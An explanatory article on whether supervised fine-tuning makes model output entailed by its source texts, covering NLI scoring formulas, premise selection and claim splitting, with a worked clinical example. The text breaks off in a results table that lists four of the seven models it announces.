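# Does supervised fine-tuning make generated text entailed by its sources?

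## Supervised fine-tuning, sources and entailment

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adapts a language model to a task by training it further on example answers. Models trained this way usually write smoothly. In many of their uses, such as summarising a patient record or explaining a passage of law, what they write should also rest on a particular text, the source. A reader can see at a glance whether a summary reads well. Whether it follows from its source takes more work to establish, and an invented case shows what the work involves. Suppose the source is this note:

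> Mr Hall, 71, came to the emergency department on Monday with palpitations. His ECG showed atrial fibrillation. He takes no anticoagulants.

A model that has to summarise the note might produce any of these sentences:

- Mr Hall's ECG showed an abnormal heart rhythm.
- Mr Hall has a history of high blood pressure.
- Mr Hall takes warfarin to prevent blood clots.

All of them are fluent, meaning that they are grammatical and sound like something a clinician would write. A reader can judge fluency without the note, but needs the note to judge whether it supports each sentence. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must accept the second. The note entails the ECG sentence, because atrial fibrillation is an abnormal heart rhythm. The blood-pressure sentence is plausible, since many people with atrial fibrillation have high blood pressure, but the note contains nothing about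 it. The warfarin sentence contradicts the note, because warfarin is an anticoagulant.

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of labelling pairs of texts in this way. An NLI model takes a premise (here the note) and a hypothesis (here one of the sentences) and assigns a probability to each of the labels entailment, neutral and contradiction. Researchers compute an entailment score from these probabilities. Lappin (2026) points out in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* that the right label depends on word meanings and world knowledge as well as on the two texts. In one of his examples, the premise describes a soccer game among several males and the hypothesis is that some men are playing a sport, which follows only for a reader who knows what soccer is.

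A text is supported by its source, or faithful to it, when all its statements follow from that source. A summary containing the blood-pressure sentence would therefore be unsupported, even though the sentence doesn't contradict the source.

Factual accuracy is truth about the world, so a true sentence can be unsupported by the source and a supported sentence can be false. If Mr Hall does have high blood pressure but the doctor left it out of the note, the sentence saying so is true but unsupported. If the doctor also copied the medication line from another patient's file, and Mr Hall has taken warfarin for years, then "Mr Hall takes no anticoagulants" is fully supported but false, and the sentence that contradicts the note is true. A model that keeps strictly to its source repeats the source's mistakes. In *EvidenceRL*, Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026) concede this about their own method, which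 rewards a model for agreeing with its evidence but does not check the evidence.

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) defined support by a test that human judges can apply. A passage P supports a statement s if an ordinary reader would affirm "According to P, s". They deliberately left truth, the quality of the source and fluency to other measures. In their main example, the passage gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, November 1968. The statement that he was 25 when the album came out passes, although the reader has to work out his age from the dates. In a harder case, the passage gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the statement is that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy is 558 minutes long. The sum is right, but the statement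 follows only for a reader who already knows that these films make up the trilogy. In borderline cases like this, the verdict depends on how much background knowledge the judge allows the reader.

### What supervised fine-tuning does

SFT starts from a pretrained model, which has learned to fill in or continue passages from a very large body of text. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Pretraining teaches the model to use language well and many facts about the world, but doesn't specifically train it to answer in the form that a hospital or a law teacher wants.

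To instil that habit, developers collect prompts and pair each with an example answer. The prompt may include a source ("summarise the following record", and then the record) or it may be a bare question. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the example answer becomes more probable given the prompt. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, define the quantity that training reduces, the loss, as an average over the dataset. For a dataset of $N$ prompts, each with its example answer, that average is

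$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(a_i \mid x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th prompt, $a_i$ its example answer, $\theta$ the weights, and $p_\theta(a_i \mid x_i)$ the probability that the model gives to the whole example answer. Since the model produces one token at a time, the loss on a single answer $a$ to a prompt $x$ is a sum over the answer's tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$:

$$-\log p_\theta(a \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(w_t \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

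Each term depends on the probability the model gives to the next token of the example, given the prompt and the example's earlier tokens. An example answer might contain "He takes no anticoagulants". If the model gives "no" a probability of 0.9 after "He takes", that token adds about 0.1 to the loss (with natural logarithms). If the model gives it 0.01, the token adds 4.6, and training adjusts the weights much more. The source appears in the formula only as part of $x$, and critics of SFT base their case on this.

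Wu and colleagues describe SFT as the standard way to train a model after pretraining, and the only workable way when a dataset has good answers but no bad ones for contrast and no means of scoring new ones. Data in specialist fields is often like this. An archive of discharge letters, for example, holds thousands of answers to imitate, but nobody has marked the poor ones. Tamo and colleagues fine-tuned models on pairs of diagnoses and written reasoning, for a task in which the model reads an intensive-care case and proposes five heart diagnoses, with reasons for each. In *RLearner-LLM*, Bao, Denny and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain why the right option in a multiple-choice question is right, using teaching material in biology, medicine and law. The models learned from 13,211 explanations that undergraduates had written for one another on PeerWise, a peer-learning platform. Some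 were incomplete, and a few contained misconceptions.

### With a source and without one

A model can also write with no source in the prompt. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, called the question-answering version of this "closed-book". They took three sets of trivia and search-engine questions, removed the accompanying documents, and fine-tuned T5 on the questions and answers alone. The model's correct answers then had to come from its parametric knowledge, meaning what its weights let it state without reading anything. Accuracy rose with model size. On one quiz dataset, the smallest version, with 220 million weights, answered 29 percent of the test questions correctly, and the version with 11 billion answered 50 percent. When the model lacked the answer, it tended to produce a realistic-looking one anyway.

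Skill at recall and skill at keeping to a document do not rise together. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, scored the leading models of late 2025 on both. One of their tests asks factual questions with no outside help. Another supplies a document, sometimes a medical or legal one, with the instruction to answer from that document only, and other language models judge whether every claim in the answer has a basis in it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 31 percent on recall and 70 percent on keeping to the document. OpenAI's o3 scored 57 and 36. (An answer that dodges the request also fails the document test, so that score measures a little more than support.)

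The question of whether SFT makes text follow from its sources applies only when the prompt supplies a source. In closed-book generation the prompt contains no source, so comparing the output with a reference work checks factual accuracy rather than entailment.

A model given a source can still answer from parametric knowledge. It can use little of Mr Hall's note and still name the right treatment because that treatment is common. Tamo and colleagues use "faithfulness gap" for this pattern, in which a model recalls correct answers that the evidence it was given does not support. The phrase also refers more loosely to any gap between how fluent or correct an output is and how well its source supports it.

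Researchers also call an explanation "faithful" when it reflects the reasoning the model actually used to reach its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for example, uses the word this way. A text can be faithful to its source without being faithful in this second sense.

### Where the question came from

Concern about whether generated text is entailed by its sources began with news summaries. By 2019, neural networks could summarize an article in new words instead of copying its sentences, and the summaries read well enough that errors could go unnoticed. In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) quote a summary of an article about a duchess expecting her second child, which said that "prince george is due to give birth". They asked crowdworkers to check summaries of 100 articles by three recent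 systems, sentence by sentence, and found errors in 8, 25 and 26 percent of them. They required the source to entail everything in the summary, so an addition that the source neither supported nor contradicted also counted as an error. This standard made NLI models a natural choice for automating the checks.

Falke and colleagues used NLI models to pick the best of several candidate summaries, with poor results. On a sample of articles that each had at least one correct and one incorrect candidate, the best NLI model reduced the share of incorrect picks from 42 to 28 percent. A weaker model that had helped slightly on that sample increased errors on new articles from 26 to 29 percent.

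Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, asked trained annotators to read 500 BBC articles, each with one-sentence summaries by four systems and by the journalist. The annotators marked every stretch of a summary that the article did not support. Between 73 and 79 percent of the machine summaries contained at least one such stretch on which all three annotators agreed. Some of these stretches misused material from the article, for example by calling a candidate for mayor a former mayor. Most added material from outside the article, and more than 90 percent of those additions were wrong. The journalists' summaries, which the systems had learned from, also contained unsupported material in 77 percent of cases. The researchers presumed that these summaries were true, because a journalist knows things that are not in the article.

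All four systems were trained on the loss given above, but only one started from pretrained weights, so only that one counts as SFT in the sense used here. Its share of fully supported summaries was the highest but still low, at 27 percent compared with 21 to 25 percent for the others.

Maynez and colleagues were more favourable towards NLI than Falke and colleagues had been. The entailment probability from their NLI model had a rank correlation of 0.43 with human judgements of support, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation for ROUGE, the usual measure of word overlap with a reference summary, stayed below 0.2. Maynez and colleagues also noted that a system can get a perfect score for support by copying an article's opening sentence, which always follows from the article, even if it summarises nothing.

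### Three views

Some researchers hold that training a model to imitate well-grounded answers teaches it their form but not how to ground an answer. Tamo and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches a model to copy the format of an answer and to cite evidence, but not how a diagnosis relates to the text cited for it. Bao and colleagues report that fine-tuned models produced fluent, confident explanations with entailment scores from 0.05 to 0.39 on a scale of 0 to 1. However, their score measures whether the explanation entails the correct answer, and it doesn't involve a source document.

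Others treat SFT as one way to make a model's text follow from its sources. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) lists it among the existing ways to train a model to keep to a given context, alongside preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own attempts. On this view, a model trained on well-supported answers will write them too, and a poor result is a reason to check the training examples.

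The remaining view is that much of the problem lies in the score. Steen, Opitz and colleagues (2023), in *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness*, cite a chatbot's reply that annotators had accepted as faithful. The reply begins "yes, i love american pancakes" and then compares them with Scotch pancakes, as its source does. No source could entail the first part, so a strict NLI test fails the whole reply. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, scored clinical-trial summaries written by three general-purpose models that he had not fine-tuned for the task, and they averaged only 0.16 to 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1. He regards NLI scores as a screening tool rather than a calibrated measurement.

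## How an entailment score is computed

To compute an entailment score, an evaluator first splits the generated text into sentences or smaller claims, then chooses a premise for each one. The premise may be the whole source, a single sentence of it or something in between. An NLI model gives its three probabilities for each pair, and a formula combines them into one number. Researchers make different choices at each step, so the same text can receive very different scores.

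### What NLI models learn from

NLI models learn from large collections of labelled pairs of texts, and nearly all the texts are short. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) built the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a set of 570,152 pairs, from photo captions. They showed crowdworkers a caption without its photo and asked for one new caption that was definitely true of the photo (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). For "Two dogs are running through a field", their sample answers were, in that order, "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch".

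The couch caption contradicts the original only if both describe the same photo. Bowman and colleagues wanted annotators to assume this, because otherwise a statement that a boat sank in the Pacific would not contradict a statement that a boat sank in the Atlantic. They also had four more people label about a tenth of the pairs. All five labels matched for 58 percent of these. Agreement was weakest on neutral, the label that an unsupported addition such as Mr Hall's high blood pressure should get.

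Captions describe simple scenes. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI, a corpus of 433,000 more pairs collected in much the same way, with premises from ten kinds of English, including government reports, fiction, travel guides and telephone calls. MultiNLI contains no clinical notes. *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain* (Romanov and Shivade, 2018) filled that gap with MedNLI, a corpus of 14,049 pairs. Four clinicians read sentences from the medical histories of hospital patients and wrote three hypotheses for each, following instructions to use their medical knowledge. For the premise "Patient has type II diabetes", the sample entailment was that the patient has a chronic condition. The sample neutral hypothesis was that the patient has hypertension, a plausible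 addition like Mr Hall's.

In a pilot, two radiologists disagreed mostly about whether a hypothesis was definitely true (entailed) or only maybe true, because one considered what generally holds and the other considered exceptions. For most of the final dataset, only one clinician labelled each pair. *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021) points out that the notes come from intensive care, so severe cases are over-represented.

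### From three probabilities to one number

An NLI model first computes a raw score for each label, $s_e$, $s_n$ and $s_c$, and then converts these into three positive numbers that add up to 1. The entailment probability, for example, is

$$e = \frac{\exp(s_e)}{\exp(s_e) + \exp(s_n) + \exp(s_c)}$$

Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, warn against treating a model's entailment scores as real probabilities, especially for texts unlike the training data. When the model gives pairs of such texts a score of 0.92, it may be right about them more or less often than 92 times in 100.

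Suppose that a generated text has $n$ sentences, and that the model gives sentence $j$ an entailment probability $e_j$ and a contradiction probability $c_j$. Three common ways to score the whole text are

$$\text{mean entailment} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e_j$$

$$\text{mean entailment minus contradiction} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (e_j - c_j)$$

$$\text{share above a threshold} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[e_j > \tau]$$

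where $\tau$ is the threshold, often 0.5, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Mean entailment and the share above a threshold run from 0 to 1. Entailment minus contradiction runs from −1 to 1.

The three sentences about Mr Hall can serve as an example, with his whole note as the premise. The probabilities are invented.

| Sentence | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
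|---|---|---|---|
| His ECG showed an abnormal heart rhythm | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| He has a history of high blood pressure | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| He takes warfarin to prevent blood clots | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.90 |

Mean entailment is (0.92 + 0.10 + 0.03) / 3 = 0.35. Entailment minus contradiction is 0.90, 0.05 and −0.87 for the three sentences, with a mean of about 0.03. Only the ECG sentence has an entailment score above 0.5, so the share is one third.

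If the warfarin sentence is replaced with another harmless-looking addition, the model might give the new sentence 0.03 for entailment, 0.90 for neutral and 0.07 for contradiction. The summary would no longer contradict the note, but mean entailment would stay at 0.35 and the share of entailed sentences at one third. Entailment minus contradiction would rise from 0.03 to 0.30.

Steen and colleagues found that this difference is informative. Their NLI model gave an entailment probability near 0 to about 2,700 texts that annotators had accepted as faithful. Almost all had a high neutral probability, whereas nearly every text that the model labelled a contradiction was unfaithful. They measured the benefit by AUC, the chance (in percent) that a randomly chosen faithful text scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one. Subtracting the contradiction probability raised AUC by 1.9 points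 on average over nine datasets. Most of the gain came from two dialogue datasets, where AUC rose by 9.1 and 6.5 points. On the five summary datasets the change was between −0.8 and +1.2 points, so for summaries the choice of formula affects how to interpret the score more than how well it detects errors.

Some formulas are much harsher on a single bad sentence. Schuster and colleagues tried taking the lowest entailment probability in the text, which would give Mr Hall's summary 0.03. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, describe a system called HallDetect that combines the differences $d_j = e_j - c_j$ by a geometric mean:

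$$\text{HallDetect score} = 1 - \left(\prod_{j=1}^{n} d_j\right)^{1/n}$$

If any difference is zero or negative, the system sets the score to 1. A high score here means the text is badly supported, the reverse of the other formulas. Mr Hall's summary gets 1 because of the warfarin sentence. Without that sentence it would still get 0.79, which is 1 minus the geometric mean of 0.90 and 0.05 (0.21).

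So the same three sentences can score 0.35, 0.03, one third or 1. Scores from different studies cannot be compared without knowing the formula used for each and whether higher or lower scores are better.

### Which text serves as the premise

Two scores with the same formula can measure different things if they use different premises. *DOCLENS* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a set of measures for generated medical text, uses three entailment checks. The first tests whether the generated note entails each claim in a note written by a person, which shows how complete the generated note is. The second tests whether the human note entails each generated claim, which shows whether the generated note includes only what matters. The third tests whether the parts of the source that the model cites entail each generated statement. Only the third measures support in the sense used here. A generated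 sentence can follow from the patient's record but fail the second check because the clinician left that detail out of the human note. The score that Bao and colleagues used takes the generated explanation itself as the premise.

When the premise is the source, the next choice is how much of it to give the model at once. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, show what can go wrong with an article of four sentences and a summary of three, the last of which the article does not support. Given the whole article and the whole summary as one pair, an NLI model put the probability of entailment at 0.91. Laban and colleagues then ran the model on every pair of one article sentence and one summary sentence. The entailment probabilities form a table with a row for each summary sentence and a column for each article sentence:

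| | Article sentence 1 | Article sentence 2 | Article sentence 3 | Article sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Summary sentence 2 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Summary sentence 3 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Their SummaC-ZeroShot method keeps the highest value in each row, which is the best support that any single article sentence gives, and averages the results. If $e_{ij}$ is the probability that article sentence $i$ entails summary sentence $j$, the score is

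$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_i e_{ij}$$

Here the highest values are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, and the score is 0.67. The unsupported sentence now shows up clearly in its own row.

Long premises can also lower scores. Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini (2024), in *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks*, found that a method using the whole document gave most of the faithful sentences scores close to 0. They attribute this to training on the common NLI datasets, where premises average 16 to 80 tokens. Nearly everything in such a premise bears on the label, so the models never learn to find the one relevant line in pages of irrelevant text. The documents in their new benchmark averaged 2,566 tokens.

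Averaging can also give a supported sentence a low score. Many NLI models accept only about 512 tokens, so the whole-document method cut longer documents into chunks and averaged the chunks' scores. Suppose a patient record fills four chunks. One entails a sentence with probability 0.9, and the other three, which are about something else, get 0.02 each. The average is 0.24, although the record plainly supports the sentence.

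Long texts hurt some NLI models more than others. Laban and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of a method's accuracy on consistent summaries and on inconsistent ones, for which random guessing scores 50 percent. A model trained on MultiNLI alone scored 56.4 percent with whole texts and 70.3 percent with pairs of sentences. A model also trained on VitaminC, a set of claims paired with Wikipedia evidence, scored 72.1 percent with both. Schuster and colleagues found that their model handled premises well beyond its training lengths as long as the hypothesis was short, and that its performance fell sharply only near the input limit. Whether a low score reflects dilution therefore depends on both the NLI model and the length of the source.

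Taking the maximum means that one mistaken high value is enough to make a sentence look supported. Laban and colleagues also trained a version that uses the full distribution of values in each row, and it reached 74.4 percent.

### Claims that need two passages

SummaC-ZeroShot assumes that each summary sentence is supported by a single source sentence. Mr Hall's note supports the statement "A 71-year-old man had atrial fibrillation", but it gives his age in the first sentence and the diagnosis in the second. Neither sentence alone entails the statement, so the maximum score may be close to 0.

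Pronouns cause the same problem. In an example from *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), the source sentence is "However, it was not implemented until 1998" and the claim is that the programming language Plankalkül was not implemented until 1998. An NLI model labelled the pair neutral because "it" can't be identified without the preceding sentence. Adding the context to the premise often made the input longer than the model's 512-token limit.

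Zhang and colleagues used word overlap to estimate how often a summary sentence draws on more than one source sentence. Their estimates ranged from 18 to 48 percent across the four datasets they describe, and in at least half of these cases the source sentences did not fit within a window of five sentences. Larger fixed blocks would therefore still miss many of them. *Verify with Caution* (2025) tests the effect of splitting the source by running the same evaluator with and without chunks on documents of more than 500 words. With chunks, the evaluator recognised fewer supported claims but rejected more unsupported ones.

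One remedy is to build a separate premise for each sentence being checked. Zhang and colleagues ranked the source sentences by how closely they related to the summary sentence, then added them to the premise one at a time. They stopped when the neutral probability no longer fell, which suggests that more text wasn't helping the model decide. This gave an average AUC of 65.8 over seven summarisation tasks, compared with 63.8 for SummaC-ZeroShot and 58.7 for whole documents. Schuster and colleagues scored each sentence separately in legal contracts averaging 80 sentences, then ran the model again on a premise made from the most strongly entailing and most strongly contradicting ones. The second run raised their average F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, from 0.42 to 0.53.

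The evidence may also be spread over several documents. Zur, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2025), in *On the Merits of LLM-Based Corpus Enrichment*, search for a set of documents that jointly entail a sentence. Their procedure starts with the document that gives the sentence the highest entailment score. If the score is at least 0.5, the search ends and the sentence counts as entailed. Otherwise the procedure adds whichever document raises the joint score most, and repeats this step until the score reaches 0.5 or the set contains $k$ documents. If the score never reaches 0.5, the sentence counts as not entailed. The score for the whole text is the percentage of entailed sentences.

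Zur and colleagues tried this on existing passages relevant to a set of search queries, with other relevant passages as the possible premises. They found that 54.6 percent of the sentences were entailed by a single document, and 68.2 percent by up to five together. Raising the limit can never lower the score, since the search stops at the first success. Some of the increase may therefore be error, because every added document gives the model another chance to reach 0.5 by mistake. The search can also miss a true combination if neither document scores well alone and it picks an unhelpful one first.

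The score also depends heavily on the pool of premises. GPT-4 wrote passages for the same queries without being given any documents. When Zur and colleagues added the top 1,000 search results to the pool, up to five documents entailed 92 percent of the sentences in these passages, compared with 84 percent for the existing passages. A text can therefore get a high score from documents that the model wasn't given when it wrote the text.

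### Splitting sentences into claims

The generated text can also be split into smaller claims. Suppose one of the three claims in "Mr Hall, who is 71, has atrial fibrillation and takes warfarin" is wrong. A strict entailment test fails the whole sentence. Scoring the claims about his age, heart and medication separately gives it two out of three and shows the reader which one is wrong. Canby, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Query-Conditioned Natural Language Inference*, make the same point about whole documents, where one label for the pair hides that most of the text agrees. Instead of splitting the text, they have the model judge whether the two documents agree on one question at a time. A generated biography of an actor can then be marked right about his profession and wrong about his date of birth.

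Splitting also makes the evidence easier to find. Zhang and colleagues examined a summary sentence which said that Lufthansa had launched a fresh legal challenge against a pilots' strike, and that the strike could cancel more than 1,000 flights. The article supported the legal challenge but not the number of flights. When they split the sentence in two, the article's line about the court case scored about twenty times as high for the legal half as for the whole sentence. Splitting raised AUC by about five points on summaries of chemistry papers, but lowered it by about three on a set of news summaries, whose sentences were already short.

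HallDetect combines several of these ideas. A language model extracts the claims, and the system cuts the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, giving up to 31 chunks. For each claim, it takes the highest entailment probability from any chunk and subtracts the highest contradiction probability from any chunk. On a set of news summaries, one NLI check of the whole summary against the whole article caught 52 percent of the unfaithful summaries, and 83 percent of its alarms were correct. HallDetect caught at least 96 percent, but only 58 to 64 percent of its alarms were correct. Oukelmoun and colleagues attribute the whole-text check's misses to a "dilution effect", in which accurate material hides a local error. They acknowledge that they changed the claims and the chunks together, so they can't tell which helped. Subtracting the highest contradiction probability from any chunk is also harsh,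 and must account for some of the extra alarms.

Searching every chunk for a contradiction can produce false contradictions when records cover several days. If a patient's ECG was normal on Monday and abnormal on Tuesday, a correct sentence about Tuesday may get a high entailment score against one chunk and a high contradiction score against another.

The split can also go wrong. *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) reports a case in which GPT-4o called a whole hypothesis neutral but judged the smaller claims extracted from it to be entailed. The model had wrongly left one claim out of the comparison. A score based on claims therefore depends on both the model that extracts them and the model that checks them.

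### Language models as judges

An evaluator can prompt a general language model to decide whether a source supports a claim, instead of using a specialised NLI model. Xie and colleagues had general models answer 1 or 0 for each claim and reported the share of claims that passed. They first compared possible judges on MedNLI, with neutral and contradiction merged into one label. GPT-4 labelled 92.8 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 81.9 percent for TRUE, a specialised NLI model. On a harder general set, the figures were 86.1 and 71.5 percent.

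Small judges can do much worse. Oukelmoun and colleagues asked language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, compressed to run on a home computer, to judge whole news summaries by reasoning step by step. The models' F1 scores fell as low as 0.32, while HallDetect, which used the same models to extract claims, scored between 0.73 and 0.77. The models date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest judges available now.

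Cost is the main reason to keep specialised models, since checking every claim in every answer takes many calls to a large model. *MiniCheck* (2024) presents a checker with 770 million weights, trained on examples written by GPT-4. The examples included claims that combine information from several sentences, which ordinary NLI training pairs rarely do. The checker matched GPT-4's accuracy at one four-hundredth of the cost.

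## The case that fine-tuning teaches form without support

The claim that SFT teaches form without support grew out of an older complaint about factual accuracy. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers. The models picked up ChatGPT's fluent, confident, well-organised style, and human raters rated them highly. But their answers were less factual than ChatGPT's, and training on broad imitation data left their scores on Natural Questions, a set of real users' factual questions, unchanged or lower.

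In *PetQA*, Kim, Ham and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in veterinary advice. They fine-tuned 14 open models on about 6,000 answers that vets had given to dog and cat owners on a Korean question site. All 14 models' replies then resembled the vets' answers more closely in wording and meaning, but 11 models scored lower on factuality, which measures how well the facts in a reply match those in the vet's answer. In a related test with photographs, the researchers read 100 replies from one fine-tuned model and found them shorter, more generic and more cautious than before fine-tuning. Shorter replies leave out more of the vet's facts, so omissions rather than errors may explain some of the drop in factuality.

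These models answered from parametric knowledge, so neither result is direct evidence about support. The theory behind them is the more general superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that later training only teaches it which format to use. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists the usual evidence: about 1,000 examples can be enough, and SFT mostly shifts the probabilities of stylistic tokens. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) makes a similar point about reasoning tasks, where imitating worked solutions can lead to superficial copying or memorisation. Bao and colleagues apply the same idea to the low-scoring explanations from their fine-tuned models.

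*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) objects that nobody has defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely enough to test the hypothesis. Critics of the hypothesis point to many tasks on which models keep improving through a lot of fine-tuning.

Even if the hypothesis is right, it implies only that SFT leaves a model about as good at using a source as it was before. Showing that SFT makes models worse at this requires measuring how well sources support their output before and after training.

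### What the loss rewards

The theoretical argument starts from the loss, which gives every token of the example answer the same weight, whether it is a comma or the dose of a drug. Suppose that a letter about Mr Hall has 60 tokens, one of which is a dose, and that a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.95. The mean loss per token is −ln 0.95, or about 0.051. If the probability of the correct dose drops to 0.5 and the other 59 tokens stay the same, the mean becomes

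$$\frac{59 \times 0.0513 + 0.6931}{60} \approx 0.062$$

This model would get the dose wrong half the time, but its mean loss is only about 0.011 higher. It could remove nearly all of that increase by giving each of the other 59 tokens a probability of 0.96 instead of 0.95, which would lower the mean to 0.052. So a model that guesses the dose but predicts the hospital's phrasing slightly better has about the same mean loss as one that usually gets the dose right.

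However, the mean understates how strongly training affects the dose. That one token now contributes 19 percent of the total loss. Training also raises a correct token's raw score in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability, so it raises the dose's score ten times as much as any other token's (0.5 compared with 0.05).

Wu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by rewriting SFT as a kind of reinforcement learning. For a prompt $x$ with example answer $a$, the gradient of the loss is

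$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = a]}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model as if it had written an answer and received a reward of 1 for matching the example exactly and 0 otherwise, divided by the probability it had given to that answer. The division makes unlikely answers count for more. Wu and colleagues regard this as a cause of instability, but it also helps a model learn facts. When they fine-tuned a model on Natural Questions, SFT raised its accuracy from 31.2 to 36.6 percent. An alternative loss that cancels the division by multiplying each token's loss by its probability lowered accuracy to 30.1 percent. SFT can evidently teach content when the training examples consist mostly of content.

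The numerator is the bigger problem for support because it rewards only a match with the example. A letter that gives Mr Hall's dose correctly but in different words gets no reward, the same as a letter with an invented dose. In practice the loss is computed token by token, so partial matches with the example count, but it includes no check of the answer against the source.

The loss also doesn't depend on how the model arrives at a token. Suppose that nine in ten patients in the training data take 5 mg of a drug and the rest take 2.5 mg. A model that ignores the records can give 5 mg a probability of 0.9 every time, and its average loss on the dose is

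$$-(0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.33$$

A model that reads the dose from the record can bring this close to 0. Averaged over 60 tokens, the reduction is about 0.005 per token, even though the first model gets the dose wrong for one patient in ten. SFT therefore rewards reading the source, but only slightly when the detail is usually the same. Experiments are needed to find out whether models learn to read it anyway.

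### A test on cardiac cases

Tamo and colleagues measured support before and after SFT on their intensive-care task, in which a model lists five heart diagnoses, most likely first, with a paragraph of reasoning for each. They had 3,700 cases for training and 1,000 for testing, and removed the sections that state a final diagnosis so the model has to work from the patient's history, examination and test results. A second task uses questions from the American bar exam, 954 for training and 173 for testing. Each question comes with a set of facts, four possible answers and a legal passage that supports the right one.

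To avoid diluting the relevant evidence, the evaluation uses several short premises built from each patient record. Each premise joins the patient's main complaint and history to one other section. For Mr Hall, one premise would combine his palpitations with the ECG report, and another with the physical examination. The hypothesis is the paragraph of reasoning. Each pair's score is the entailment probability minus the contradiction probability, both from an NLI model trained partly on MedNLI.

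Tamo and colleagues call the result "grounding" and report its average and maximum. Average grounding is the mean over all the premises. Maximum grounding is the value furthest from 0, whether positive or negative, so it reflects the strongest evidence for or against the reasoning. They average both measures over the first three diagnoses and multiply by 100, giving a scale from −100 to 100.

EvidenceRL, their own method, uses grounding as part of a reward:

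$$R = r_f + r_c + 2 \cdot \frac{r_g + 1}{2}$$

Here $r_f$ is 1 if the output has the required format and 0 otherwise, $r_c$ is the share of the first three diagnoses that match a recorded one, and $r_g$ is maximum grounding on its original scale of −1 to 1. An answer in the right format with two of three diagnoses correct and grounding of 0.4 earns 1 + 0.67 + (0.4 + 1) = 3.07. Going from full contradiction to full entailment adds 2 points, as much as the maximum for format and correctness together. The model writes eight answers to each case, and the training procedure, GRPO, makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

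EvidenceRL was compared with five alternatives. Three involve no training: using the model as it is, letting it criticise its draft and look up medical texts, and taking a vote over ten answers. The other two are supervised fine-tuning and a form of preference optimisation.

Eight language models, rather than doctors, generated the SFT examples by answering the training cases, producing up to 29,600 outputs. Tamo and colleagues kept an output only if at least two of its first three diagnoses were correct and had maximum grounding above 0.5 (on a scale of −1 to 1). They allowed at most two outputs per patient, which left 4,534 examples from 2,634 patients. So by the NLI model's standard, most of the reasoning in these examples was well supported, as defenders of SFT would want.

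### What happened to grounding

The table shows the seven models that Tamo and colleagues fine-tuned, before and after SFT. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of weights. F1, which here balances wrong diagnoses against missed ones, covers the first three models. The share of diagnoses that are correct is the share that are both correct and grounded, divided by the fraction of correct diagnoses that are grounded. Tamo and colleagues report both of those figures.

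| Model | F1 | Diagnoses correct (%) | Average grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 37.0 → 49.1 | 44 → 62 | 45.3 → 34.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.2 → 47.2 | 48 → 62 | 19.4 → 24.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51.3 → 35.2 | 61 → 62 | 46.9 → 8.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 44.2 → 39.9 | 53 → 60 | 34.3 → 2.1 |
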